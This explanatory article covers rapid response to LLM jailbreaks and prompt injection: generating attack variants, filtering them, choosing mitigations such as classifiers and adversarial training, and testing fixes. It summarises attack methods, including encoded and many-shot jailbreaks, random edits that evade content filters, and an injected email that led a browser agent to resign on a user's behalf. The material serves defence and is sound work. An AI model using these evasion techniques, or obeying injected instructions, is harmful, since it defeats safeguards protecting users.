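The aggressive bandit had almost three times as many successes as the subtle one, but it covered fewer requests and its attacks were more alike. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reported that the system more than doubled the success rate of random combination on all three models in the study, but this is true only of the aggressive setting.

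A run took 10 to 12 hours and used 70 to 120 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). Responders can do some of that work before an incident. A bandit trained on the weaker Mistral-7B still succeeded in up to 25.4% of attempts when used on Llama-3-70B without retraining.

The bandit is also limited to the tactics in its catalogue. To generate variants of a newly reported attack, an operator would have to add its tactic to the catalogue, use it in every combination and let the bandit choose only the requests. Zymet and colleagues instead kept the request constant and let the bandit choose the tactic. They tested this on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with up to 150 attempts per request, and found a working attack for 93.4% of the requests on Llama-3-70B and for all of them on Mistral-7B.

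### Mutation and selection

Genetic algorithms imitate natural selection. They score a population of candidates for "fitness", keep the best, alter and combine them to make the next generation, and repeat until they find a good enough solution or reach a limit. *NAAMSE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, bases the fitness score on the target's replies, so each generation builds on the prompts that came closest to working.

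Unit 42's simpler method starts from a question's keyword, some related action words and a list of stock phrases unrelated to the question. At each step the software makes one random edit, such as adding a phrase, repeating the keyword or deleting a word. After at most 50 edits it sends the result to the target and scores the reply. Nothing guides the edits along the way, so the method is closer to random search than to evolution. It costs very little to run because it needs no language model to write the variants. Unit 42 stopped at 100 variants per question, though its workflow can start again if none succeeds.

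Unit 42 describes its variants as preserving the original meaning, but deleting a word at random can destroy the request that the edit is supposed to disguise. In its most striking result, a separate content filter labelled 97% to 99% of the variants harmless, and Unit 42 counted all of these as evasions. But even the most vulnerable of the models that answered questions gave ingredients for only 20% to 75% of the variants, depending on the weapon. Some of the variants counted as evasions may no longer have asked for anything, in which case the filter was right to label them harmless.

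### Rewarding an attacker for difference

To stop an attacker from repeating itself as Perez and colleagues' had done, Beutel and colleagues in 2024 used a reward made of four parts multiplied together:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{difference}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

The reward is the product of four factors, so the attacker can't earn a high reward by neglecting one of them. The first measures whether the attack worked, and the second whether it resembles a sample attack written for the assigned goal. The third measures how far the attack differs from earlier ones in the same sequence, calculated as 1 minus its similarity to the closest one. Before comparing two attacks, the researchers removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that what remained was mostly style and tactics. The fourth penalises length, because the attacker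 could otherwise make its attacks look original by padding them with arbitrary text.

In training, the attacker made five attempts in a row at each goal, and in testing it made ten. The researchers applied the resemblance part only to the first attempt in a sequence and the difference part to the later ones. An operator could use the same arrangement for proliferation by putting the seed attack in place of the sample. The results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, show the trade-off:

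| Method | Success rate per attempt | Diversity of attacks | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Training for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The 79% is the share of attacks that drew a reply OpenAI's general moderation classifier flagged as unsafe. Only 3% drew a reply that met the assigned goal. The attacker had mostly learned to provoke something offensive, whatever goal it was given. In the prompt-injection experiments, where success was measured only by whether the assigned goal was met, the full method reached 35%. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

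This method takes a lot of compute up front to train the attacker. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained a fairly small attacker, with 14 billion parameters, and used 36,864 attacks in each run. The method is therefore hard to justify in the first hours of an incident unless the operator already has a trained attacker to run on the seed.

### How Google expands its catalogue of attacks

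Google routinely generates variants of known attacks to defend Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail and Docs. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company collects attacks from its human and automated red teams, outside researchers and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, label its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. A system called Simula then generates variants of the catalogued attacks. Google splits the variants into a training set for retraining its defences and a validation set for measuring them. It also runs simulated attacks on Workspace apps with a new defence switched on and then off.

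*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simula, a general tool for making artificial data. A language model first breaks the subject into factors and expands each into a taxonomy, a tree of increasingly narrow categories. For prompt injection, one tree might list the places where an attacker can hide text, from calendar invitations to shared spreadsheets, and another the actions an attacker might want. Simula picks a branch from each tree, turns the combination into a written scenario, and produces several examples of it. It makes some of the examples more complicated, and a critic model rejects or repairs those that don't meet the requirements.

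The trees are meant to stop the data from clustering around the most obvious cases, but they are incomplete. On the more conceptual topics the researchers tested, Simula's trees scored 0.78 for completeness against trees made by human experts, while a single prompt to the same model scored 0.50. The full system needs up to five times as many model calls per example as a basic version. The critic's rejection rate ranged from 2% on questions about cyber threats to 61% on law exams, a subject in which the model that generated the data was weak. None of these experiments measured how well Simula expands attacks, but Davidson and Harkous (2026), in *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world*, say that it supplies most of the synthetic data for the safety classifiers of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

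Gavish reports that the Workspace process "has boosted synthetic data generation by 75%", but doesn't say whether the increase is in volume or speed, or how many of the extra examples passed any check. The figure measures data production, not how many attacks the defences block or how quickly Google fixes vulnerabilities.

### Why generators repeat a few tactics

An attacker that learns from its successes tends to produce a narrower range of attacks over time. Almost every attack fails at the start of training, so the few early successes determine what the attacker learns. It then produces more attacks like those, which lead to more successes of the same kind, and the reward offers nothing extra for finding a second tactic that works equally well.

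Tava measured this in three training runs that rewarded success alone. In the first rounds, only 40 to 82 of every 1,536 attacks succeeded. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of the successes in the first three rounds and 63% in the last three. Over the same runs, the share of goals the attacker reached on its first attempt rose from almost none to between 58% and 81%, so the success rate alone would have shown improvement without revealing the growing reliance on fiction and hypotheticals.

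The average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal fell by 37% to 39%. Part of that drop is a measurement artifact, because the attacks grew longer and the embeddings of long texts tend to be closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the drop was 28% to 32%. In two runs the attacks became more varied before they narrowed, so an early check would have missed the narrowing. The experiment provides better evidence that the attacks narrowed than of why they did, because it had no comparison group with a different reward and no person checked the tactic labels.

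Language models also repeat themselves without training. Davidson and colleagues found that when a model writes many scenarios one at a time from the same requirements, the scenarios become increasingly alike. They address this by asking for several at once, or by showing the model its previous attempts and asking for something different.

Training a model on repetitive variants can make it more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study in which developers trained a model to resist prompt injections that clustered around two templates. Attacks from a family the model had not seen then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

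### Breadth and depth

With a limited number of attempts, an operator can try many techniques briefly or a few thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis cite figures from *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for AI agents. A search that only refined earlier successes succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81.

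Damianakis and Psounis built their own tool, AutoPI, to do both. It works from a taxonomy of prompt injections with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each test scenario, a language model writes one injection per sub-technique. If an injection fails, a judge model diagnoses why, and the writing model produces up to three more versions of the same sub-technique. Counting the starting template, that makes at most 529 attempts per scenario. Against Qwen3.6-35B, a current open model, AutoPI found working injections for more than 90% of the techniques, while none of the rival tools exceeded 65%. But a rival trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in more scenarios with the same amount of compute.

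Scoring AutoPI on the taxonomy it works from is somewhat circular. Damianakis and Psounis reduced this problem by labelling every tool's attacks from the text alone, ignoring the intended technique. Some circularity remains because a taxonomy can't be used to identify techniques missing from it.

A broad search alone can also understate how serious a particular weakness is. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which a general adaptive attacker, with 150 attempts per scenario, broke 40% of scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash. An attacker restricted to one technique, which disguises injected text as another part of the conversation, broke 64%. The general attacker could use that technique too but evidently didn't pursue it far enough. This is a reason to explore close variants of a reported attack thoroughly before using the remaining budget on neighbouring techniques.

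### Judging a set of variants

However the variants were produced, the operator has to check at least that each one still works on the unrepaired system. A variant that never worked will also fail after the fix, making the fix look better than it is. The judge has to confirm that the reply served the variant's own goal, a test that Beutel and colleagues' attacker mostly failed.

A variant may also work because it exploits a different weakness from the original attack. Damianakis and Psounis warn that a model asked to write an attack using one technique sometimes uses another or mixes several. One way to check is to remove the part of the attack that is supposed to matter and try again. If the maths tutor still gives the answer without the play, the play wasn't the reason it complied.

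Measuring how different the variants are is harder. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes two common measures, the number of short word sequences that texts share and the distance between their embeddings. Superficial changes in wording can make variants appear more diverse on either measure. Beutel and colleagues found that one earlier method scored well on diversity although its attacks looked much the same to a human reader.

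The remaining check is whether any families are missing, which requires a list of families to compare against. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), another red-teaming system for agents, counts how many combinations of risk category and attack strategy its samples cover. The count kept rising as it generated more samples. An operator can use this count to decide when to stop generating variants, since a count that is still rising means there are more families to find.

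Counting filled categories doesn't show whether one of them dominates. *ASPIRE* therefore uses two further measures. If $p_i$ is the share of variants in family *i*, and there are *K* families on the list, they are

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

*H*, the normalised entropy, is 1 when the variants fall evenly across all the families and 0 when they all fall in one. *D*, the Gini-Simpson index, is the chance that two variants picked at random belong to different families. A stray success in a rare family barely changes *D*, while *H* is more sensitive to empty families.

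### From 1,000 variants to 90

The earlier invented report describes a coding assistant that writes exploits when the request is disguised in a certain way. In this example, the response team generates 1,000 variants with the summarise-and-rewrite method and then checks them. The numbers are made up, but the order of the checks is sensible because the first one takes little compute and reduces the number of runs on the target.

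| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Not a complete attack: the generator refused, or left a blank where the goal belongs | 80 | 920 |
| Fails in all of 5 tries on the unrepaired assistant | 410 | 510 |
| Works just as well without the disguise | 60 | 450 |
| Almost identical to another variant | 90 | 360 |
| Uses the same template as another variant | 270 | 90 |

If the team had tested its fix on all 1,000 variants, 490 would have counted as blocked even if the fix did nothing. Five tries is still a rough screen, because a variant that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five. Twenty tries would cut that chance to 12% but raise the number of runs from 4,600 to 18,400.

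Software can find near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. Tava counted two attacks as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.95, but noted that paraphrases of one template can fall below such a cutoff. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the remaining 360 and group the attacks that share a template.

The 270 variants removed at the last step can still help train a safety classifier. Many apply the same disguise to different exploits, so the classifier can learn to recognise the disguise whatever the request. They add much less to a test, because 20 copies of one template provide little more evidence than one.

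Before starting, the team listed eight families of disguise that might exploit the weakness. The generator covered one family well but produced no templates in three others. Its 90 templates fall into five families, in counts of 63, 14, 8, 4 and 1. *H* is 0.45 and *D* is 0.48, compared with 1 and 0.875 for an even spread across all eight.

The team next asks for 100 variants in each empty family. If all 100 in a family fail, the success rate of such variants is below about 3%, by the rule of thumb for repeated failures. The weakness may not extend to that family, or the generator may be bad at writing that kind of attack. To find out which, the team needs someone who knows the technique to write a few variants by hand.

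## Choosing and applying a mitigation

The coding assistant's team now has 90 distinct working variants of the reported attack and must decide where in the system to stop them. The options differ in how quickly the team can apply them and in how many unknown attacks they would also stop. Quick fixes tend to be narrow, so the team can apply one first while it works on a broader one. The exception is withdrawing access, which is quick and stops every attack but also locks out every legitimate user.

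| Mitigation | What it takes to apply | What it stops besides the known attack | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | A settings change | Attacks that contain the same text | Attackers reword |
| Rule about tools | A settings change | Any attack that needs the forbidden action | Honest tasks need the action too |
| Changed system instructions | A text edit and a round of tests | Some rewordings | The model doesn't always follow them |
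| Retrained safety classifier | Hours to train and test, sometimes days to release | Most close variants and some distant ones | New kinds of attack get through, and similar harmless requests don't |
| Routing to a weaker model | A settings change, if a classifier is already running | Nothing extra, but a flagged attack gains less | The classifier doesn't flag the attack |
| Adversarially trained model | A new training run | Possibly many related attacks | Training is slow, and the model may learn only the attacks it saw |
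| Withdrawal of access | A decision | Everything | Everyone loses the service |

### Rules and pattern filters

Google built its Workspace defences so that staff can change some of them without training a model. Gavish describes a central policy engine with rules about which tools the assistant can call, which it can call in sequence and how it handles web addresses. For an urgent threat, staff can add what Google calls a "point fix", such as a regular expression (a pattern that matches particular strings of characters). Point fixes take effect sooner than retrained defences would, but Gavish does not say how much sooner or how many attacks they stop.

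Besides missing reworded attacks, a pattern filter can block harmless requests. If the maths tutor's operator blocked every request containing the word "play", a pupil who asked about the odds in a game two children play would get no help.

A rule about tools doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, but it can block legitimate work. An assistant that can't send email after reading a stranger's message can't reply to strangers, which may be what its owner wanted it to do. Tool rules also don't stop a jailbreak when the answer itself is harmful, as with the coding assistant's exploits.

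### Changed instructions

The operator can also add a warning about the new attack to the system prompt. Google similarly rewrites the instructions for its defences that are themselves language models, and tests each version against newly generated attacks.

Adding an instruction to the model's prompt requires no training, and because the model interprets the instruction, it can cover wordings that a pattern-matching filter would miss. This fix is unreliable because the model may follow the attacker's text instead, which is also why prompt injection works. A new instruction can also change how the model responds to unrelated requests, so the operator has to rerun its tests on harmless traffic even after a one-line edit.

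### Retraining a safety classifier

The generated variants are most useful for retraining a classifier. Engineers label the variants as attacks, add a similar number of harmless requests and train the classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier then scores each new request, and the system blocks those above a threshold.

A team could make any classifier block more attacks by lowering its threshold, even if the classifier were no better at telling attacks from harmless requests. To rule this out, testers can compare the old and new classifiers at thresholds where both block the same share of harmless requests.

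Peng and colleagues did this in the 2024 experiment that introduced jailbreak proliferation. They built a test called RapidResponseBench to measure how well an operator can block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each had an input guard, a safety classifier that checks requests before they reach the model. The guard was Llama Guard 2, an open model from Meta.

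The researchers attacked these systems with six published strategies. They also prepared an altered version of each strategy and kept it from the defences, to imitate attackers who adapt a technique after the operator blocks it.

| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking model rewrites a request until the target complies | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
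| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a task, such as completing a table or a program | The task is to complete a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Persuades the target to put a warning on harmful answers instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer begins |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Moves towards the forbidden subject over several messages | Encodes the messages |
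| Cipher | Encodes the request as a Caesar cipher or ASCII numbers | Uses Morse code |

They used one set of 100 harmful requests to make the training attacks, a second set to test the familiar versions and a third to test the altered ones. Many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o, so they left out that pairing. Each defence saw a few successful examples of each strategy, at first only one, along with up to 1,000 attempted variants. The five defences were:

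- **Pattern filter:** a language model wrote a regular expression for each known attack and variant, and revised it if it also matched harmless requests. The system blocked anything that matched any of the patterns.
- **Fine-tuned guard:** the researchers trained the input guard further on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless requests.
- **Embedding classifier:** a simple statistical model sorted requests by their embeddings.
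- **Guard with examples:** the guard received no training, but for each new request it saw the five most similar known attacks.
- **Defence prompt:** a language model wrote a short reminder, which the system added to the user's request before the target model read it.

### What one example was enough for

With one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the familiar versions and 93.6% on the altered ones. At those averages, an attack that had worked half the time would work 0.2% of the time in its familiar form and 3.2% in its altered form.

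The pattern filter also did well on the familiar versions, cutting their success more than fifteenfold, but it lost far more of its effect on the altered ones. Peng and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but it may be the way the filter works. A regular expression matches characters, and a request in Morse code has almost no characters in common with the same request in a Caesar cipher. The guard, by contrast, had already learned to recognise harmful requests before the experiment, so the new examples could build on what it knew.

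More variants helped the fine-tuned guard most, cutting the attack success rate from 12% to about 1.3%. The success rates against the pattern filter and the embedding classifier only halved, and the defence prompt barely improved. But with no variants, the defence prompt did better than both the pattern filter and the fine-tuned guard. An operator with only one reported attack could reasonably start with a defence prompt, then switch to a fine-tuned guard once it has variants.

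To measure the effect on ordinary users, the researchers sent the systems harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. All five defences refused more of these requests than the original system did. The increase was very small for the fine-tuned guard, partly because the researchers had set its threshold to keep refusals at their original level. Its training data also included WildChat requests, so it might refuse more harmless requests on a service with different users.

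The experiment has other limits. Its models date from 2023 and 2024 and are all far weaker than current ones. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker could probe a repaired system and adjust. They also note that an attacker who knew how the response worked might design attacks to evade it.

A classifier built from a language model shares that model's weaknesses. The guard at first caught every many-shot attack, but it is a language model that tends to follow instructions, and the attack got through once the researchers changed it to exploit this tendency.

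### From the experiment to deployed safeguards

Anthropic adopted the experiment's method six months later, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are meant for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main protection is a set of safety classifiers. An early version had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's tests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company expected to reinforce the classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, partly by training them on generated variants.

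Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of this approach on about 16,000 prompts that human red-teamers had written to attack earlier classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half, trained a classifier on those variants and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is better evidence than the benchmark in two ways. People wrote the attacks while trying to break a real defence, and the test set came later than the training set, as it would in an incident. But Anthropic retrained the classifier after the red-teaming ended, so nobody had attacked the new version.

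After the repair, the classifier blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult but harmless biology exam questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought it could reverse this increase by training the classifier on more generated examples of harmless advanced biology. It would have to do something similar for each subject, since a classifier learns the boundary between forbidden and permitted content from examples of both.

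Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but releasing it could take days. Anthropic expected to make most adjustments in one to ten days, and allowed weeks or months for attacks that needed a new kind of defence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the jailbreaks it had learned of privately, through its bug bounty and outside testers, had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. It had fixed all but the most recent. It didn't say how long the fixes took or which step was slow.

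Running classifiers on every exchange also takes computing power. The first published version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its practical use, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). That paper presents a successor that uses less computation, is more robust and produces fewer false positives. CNAS reports that by January 2026, Anthropic's approach had for the first time undergone testing in which no universal jailbreak was found. Anthropic has changed its classifiers repeatedly since 2025, and it runs a bug bounty on the new version before a significant change.

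A classifier also has to run on all the traffic it is meant to protect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the ASL-3 classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people could access, between May 2025 and April 2026. Retraining would not have helped there. An operator who releases a fix should therefore send the same few blocked requests through every route into the model, including internal tools and contractors' accounts. Anthropic was already sending identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's clouds in February, two months before the gap closed.

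### How a fixed classifier decays

Even without a new incident, a classifier gets worse as attackers move on to other techniques. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dating from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers sampled them in proportion to their popularity, or to how fast it was rising, to approximate what people were using each day.

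A detector trained on the first month of data and never retrained missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining every week recovered almost all of the loss. With thresholds that wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests, a detector that was never retrained caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and one retrained weekly caught 99.7%. The retrained detector did equally well whether people labelled each week's requests or it labelled them itself. By the last month, the detector that was never retrained caught only 94.5%, while one retrained on its own labels still caught 99.7%, even if it was retrained only once a month.

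Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks in this collection changed slowly. Each week's attacks were similar enough to the previous week's for the detector to recognise them and then learn their new features. But self-labelling needs enough human labels to start with. When the initial human labels covered one week instead of a month, monthly retraining on the detector's own labels barely helped. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% without retraining and 99.8% with retraining on human labels.

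A detector also can't label attacks it doesn't recognise. The researchers tested two automated attack methods, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from the training data. Among the attacks that drew a harmful answer, the regularly retrained detector caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG.

For such cases Piet and colleagues built a second tool, which examines a request's effect on a model. When a request produces a harmful answer, the tool separates the jailbreak from the question it carries, attaches the jailbreak to ten other forbidden questions and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the tool reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, which is too many for automatic retraining, and the researchers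 suggest using it to alert an analyst to possible new attacks.

The exact rates apply to single-message jailbreaks from 2023. The researchers assumed that the people who wrote them were not trying to evade this detector. Attackers who can test their prompts against a classifier would probably reduce its accuracy faster. The findings are a reason for operators to retrain the classifier on a schedule as well as after each report, and to have people label a sample from any new jailbreak family.

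### Routing to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request, the system can pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. A programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier still gets an answer, so each false positive does less damage and the operator can set a lower threshold. During an incident, an operator could also send every request on the affected subject to the weaker model until a better fix is ready.

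Routing helps only if the classifier catches the attack and the weaker model can't do the harmful task. It would not have prevented the exploit demonstration in the Amazon case, because even the small Haiku 4.5 could produce it. The baseline comparison that an operator runs to rate a jailbreak's severity therefore also shows whether routing is worth using.

### Retraining the model: OpenAI's Atlas

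All the fixes so far leave the model as it was. In adversarial training, developers instead train the model on attacks until it resists them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated version for the agent in Atlas, a web browser. The agent reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, so an attacker can try to divert it with text in any email, document or website it opens. OpenAI calls the process a rapid response loop. It works like this:

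1. An attacker model, itself a language model, drafts a prompt injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker studies the record, revises the injection and tries again, several times over, before it settles on a final version.
4. The attacker improves from one attack to the next through reinforcement learning.
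5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that currently work, and teaches it to ignore the injected instructions and keep to the user's task.
6. Staff use the records of successful attacks to improve other layers, such as monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and safeguards in the surrounding software.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox containing instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Earlier automated tools had mostly achieved simpler results, such as getting a model to output a certain phrase or make a single unwanted tool call. This attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

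It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. One class of these attacks prompted the security update that OpenAI announced in December 2025, which gave all Atlas users a retrained agent and strengthened the safeguards around it.

OpenAI says its staff can also start the loop from a live attack, by having it imitate techniques they see outsiders using, and then use the results to change the defences. This would be proliferation from a real seed attack, with the simulator confirming which variants work. OpenAI gave no example of having done this.

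OpenAI's automated attacker can read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show users. It can use that reasoning to identify why an attempt failed and revise the injection, so OpenAI has a better chance of finding a weakness before outsiders do.

OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so it is unknown how much safer the update made Atlas. It also did not publish the time from discovery to release. Adversarial training can backfire when the attacks are too similar, as it did for the model trained on two templates of prompt injection. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading model is so expensive that its built-in safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks, which is one reason to keep a separate classifier that engineers can update more often.

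OpenAI doesn't expect prompt injection to ever be fully solved. It advises Atlas users to give the agent narrow tasks, keep it logged out of sites it doesn't need, and check carefully before approving a purchase or an email.

### Withdrawing access

Switching off the model is the only fix that works before anyone understands the attack. Taking Fable 5 offline for 19 days prevented misuse through Anthropic's service, but it also stopped people from using the model to repair vulnerabilities.

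Withdrawing only part of a service causes less disruption than withdrawing all of it. An operator can suspend the account behind an attack, though the attacker may open another. The operator can also disable one feature, such as an agent's access to email, or limit a risky subject to users whose identity it has checked.

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards use checks of this kind to exempt some users from the classifiers. A life sciences company that needs answers about dangerous pathogens can apply for an exemption, and since November 2025 exemptions at large organisations have covered only the employees who need them. These exemptions make it easier to tighten a classifier in an emergency, because the people it is most likely to block by mistake can get one. However, each exemption is also a way around the safeguards, for instance if someone steals an exempt user's credentials.

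A developer that has released a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

### Corrupted reports

Retraining a classifier on reported attacks gives the people who send the reports some influence over it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that deliberately corrupted reports can damage a classifier retrained on variants of them.

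The first precaution is to vet reports before generating variants from them, because proliferation turns one bad report into many bad examples. When Huang and colleagues had a language model screen the reports, it missed about 10% of the corrupted ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the genuine ones, so screening is useful but not enough by itself. The engineer who reproduces an attack can also remove anything the attack doesn't need to work, and the operator can limit how much of the training set comes from any one source.

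The second precaution is to inspect the generated data. The checks that the coding assistant's team ran on its 1,000 variants help, because they remove text that is labeled as an attack but doesn't work as one. Someone should also read a random sample, grouped by the report it came from. After training, the team can compare the old and new classifiers on ordinary requests, subject by subject, because a sudden rise in refusals about tax law, for example, would hardly show in an overall average.

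The third is to make the update reversible. The operator stores the previous classifier, records which report each training example came from and releases the new version to a small share of traffic first. If something goes wrong, the operator can restore the old version within minutes, delete every training example derived from the suspect report and retrain. Restoring the old classifier also reopens the original weakness, so the team should leave its pattern filter or tool rule in place until it has confirmed that the new classifier works reliably.

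### When one failure is too many

All of this happens after somebody has found the weakness, and until the fix goes live the attack works. Suppose that while a jailbreak is usable, people use it to cause serious harm *r* times a day on average, at random moments, and that it stays usable for *T* days. The chance of at least one such harm is

$$1 - e^{-rT}.$$

If a harm happens once in 50 days on average, it has an 18% chance of happening during a ten-day gap and a 4% chance during a two-day gap. A shop whose chatbot gives away discount codes can accept the 4% and refund a few orders. If the harm is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, 4% is far too high, and a faster response can reduce that chance but not eliminate it.

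The *T* in this formula runs from the moment an attacker first has the jailbreak, which may be long before the operator hears of it. Faster retraining shortens only the last part of that period. Peng and colleagues note that operators have a better chance of responding in time if people first use a new jailbreak for minor things, such as making a model swear, because someone may notice it before anyone uses it for something worse. Rapid response also works better if the harm takes many exchanges with the model, since a fix can arrive partway through.

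Anthropic's case for its ASL-3 safeguards depends on that last condition. Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. In 2025 it predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. An attacker with a months-long project would find it hard to rely on such access, but one who needed only a single detailed plan could get it on the first day a jailbreak was available.

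Anthropic acknowledges that it is unsure which case is more realistic and that its protection is weaker in the second. By February 2026, it knew of no public universal jailbreak of these safeguards. That record was better than it had predicted, but it would not include a jailbreak kept secret.

Anthropic says it aims to prevent harms of this size, because rare catastrophes give little early warning and leave no room for trial and error. One way to do this is to remove dangerous material from the training data, since a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model lacks. Anthropic did this to some extent for Claude Opus 4.6. Similarly, developers can require a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible, such as transferring money.

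## Testing whether the fix holds

Suppose the coding assistant's team has retrained its safety classifier on the generated variants, and the pattern filter from the first day of the incident is still running. Before removing the filter and closing the incident, the team runs seven tests on a copy of the repaired system.

1. **Replay the seed attack.** Engineers rerun the reported attack word for word, at least as many times as they did to reproduce it.
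2. **Try held-out variants.** These belong to the same families as the training attacks but use templates the classifier has never seen.
3. **Try whole families left out of the fix.** No template from these families went into training, so they stand in for what attackers may try next.
4. **Run an adaptive attack.** A person or a tool attacks the repaired system, sees what it blocks and revises the attack.
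5. **Measure harmless traffic.** The team counts how many ordinary requests the old and new classifiers block.
6. **Rerun old vulnerabilities.** Retraining can change how the classifier treats attacks that have nothing to do with this incident, including some that the team fixed long ago.
7. **Compare the system with and without the fix.** The same attacks and requests go through both versions, so that the team can see what the fix itself changed.

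The replay comes first because it takes minutes and catches basic failures, such as a classifier that isn't running on the route the attack used. An adaptive attack can take days, so it is rarely worth starting one on a fix that fails the earlier tests.

### Keeping the test attacks apart from the fix

The team has to set its test attacks aside before it trains anything. If it picks them at random, variants of the same template will end up in both the training set and the test set, and the classifier will pass by recognising templates from its training data. The test variants need templates that aren't used in training, and if the team holds out a family of attacks, it has to keep every variant in that family out of training.

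Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much worse classifiers do at spotting malicious prompts when the test prompts come from a collection they weren't trained on. Fomin trained the classifiers on 18 public collections of attacks and harmless text, and scored them by the chance that they rank a random attack above a random harmless request. They scored 0.997 on held-out examples from the same collections, but 0.912 when Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it. Accuracy on individual collections fell by between 1 and 25 percentage points. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise each collection's formatting instead of the attacks in it.

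Generated variants allow the same shortcut. If one language model wrote all the attacks and real users wrote all the harmless requests, a classifier can do well by recognising the model's prose. The team can remove this shortcut by having the same model write harmless requests in the same disguise.

Developers split their data in other ways too. In one test for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training, which guards against a classifier that has learned particular people's habits. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that misused an email tool and kept a calendar tool for testing.

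A held-out set also becomes less reliable each time engineers look at the results and retrain, because they fit the fix a little more closely to those particular attacks. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test for language models, keeps its attacks secret partly to prevent this. A response team can have one person keep a final set of attacks that the engineers don't see until the fix is ready for release.

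### What a clean result rules out

The rule of thumb for repeated failures, 3/*n*, gives an upper limit at 95% confidence. The limit is the success rate *p* at which *n* independent tries would all fail only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With no successes in 300 trials, the limit is 0.99%.

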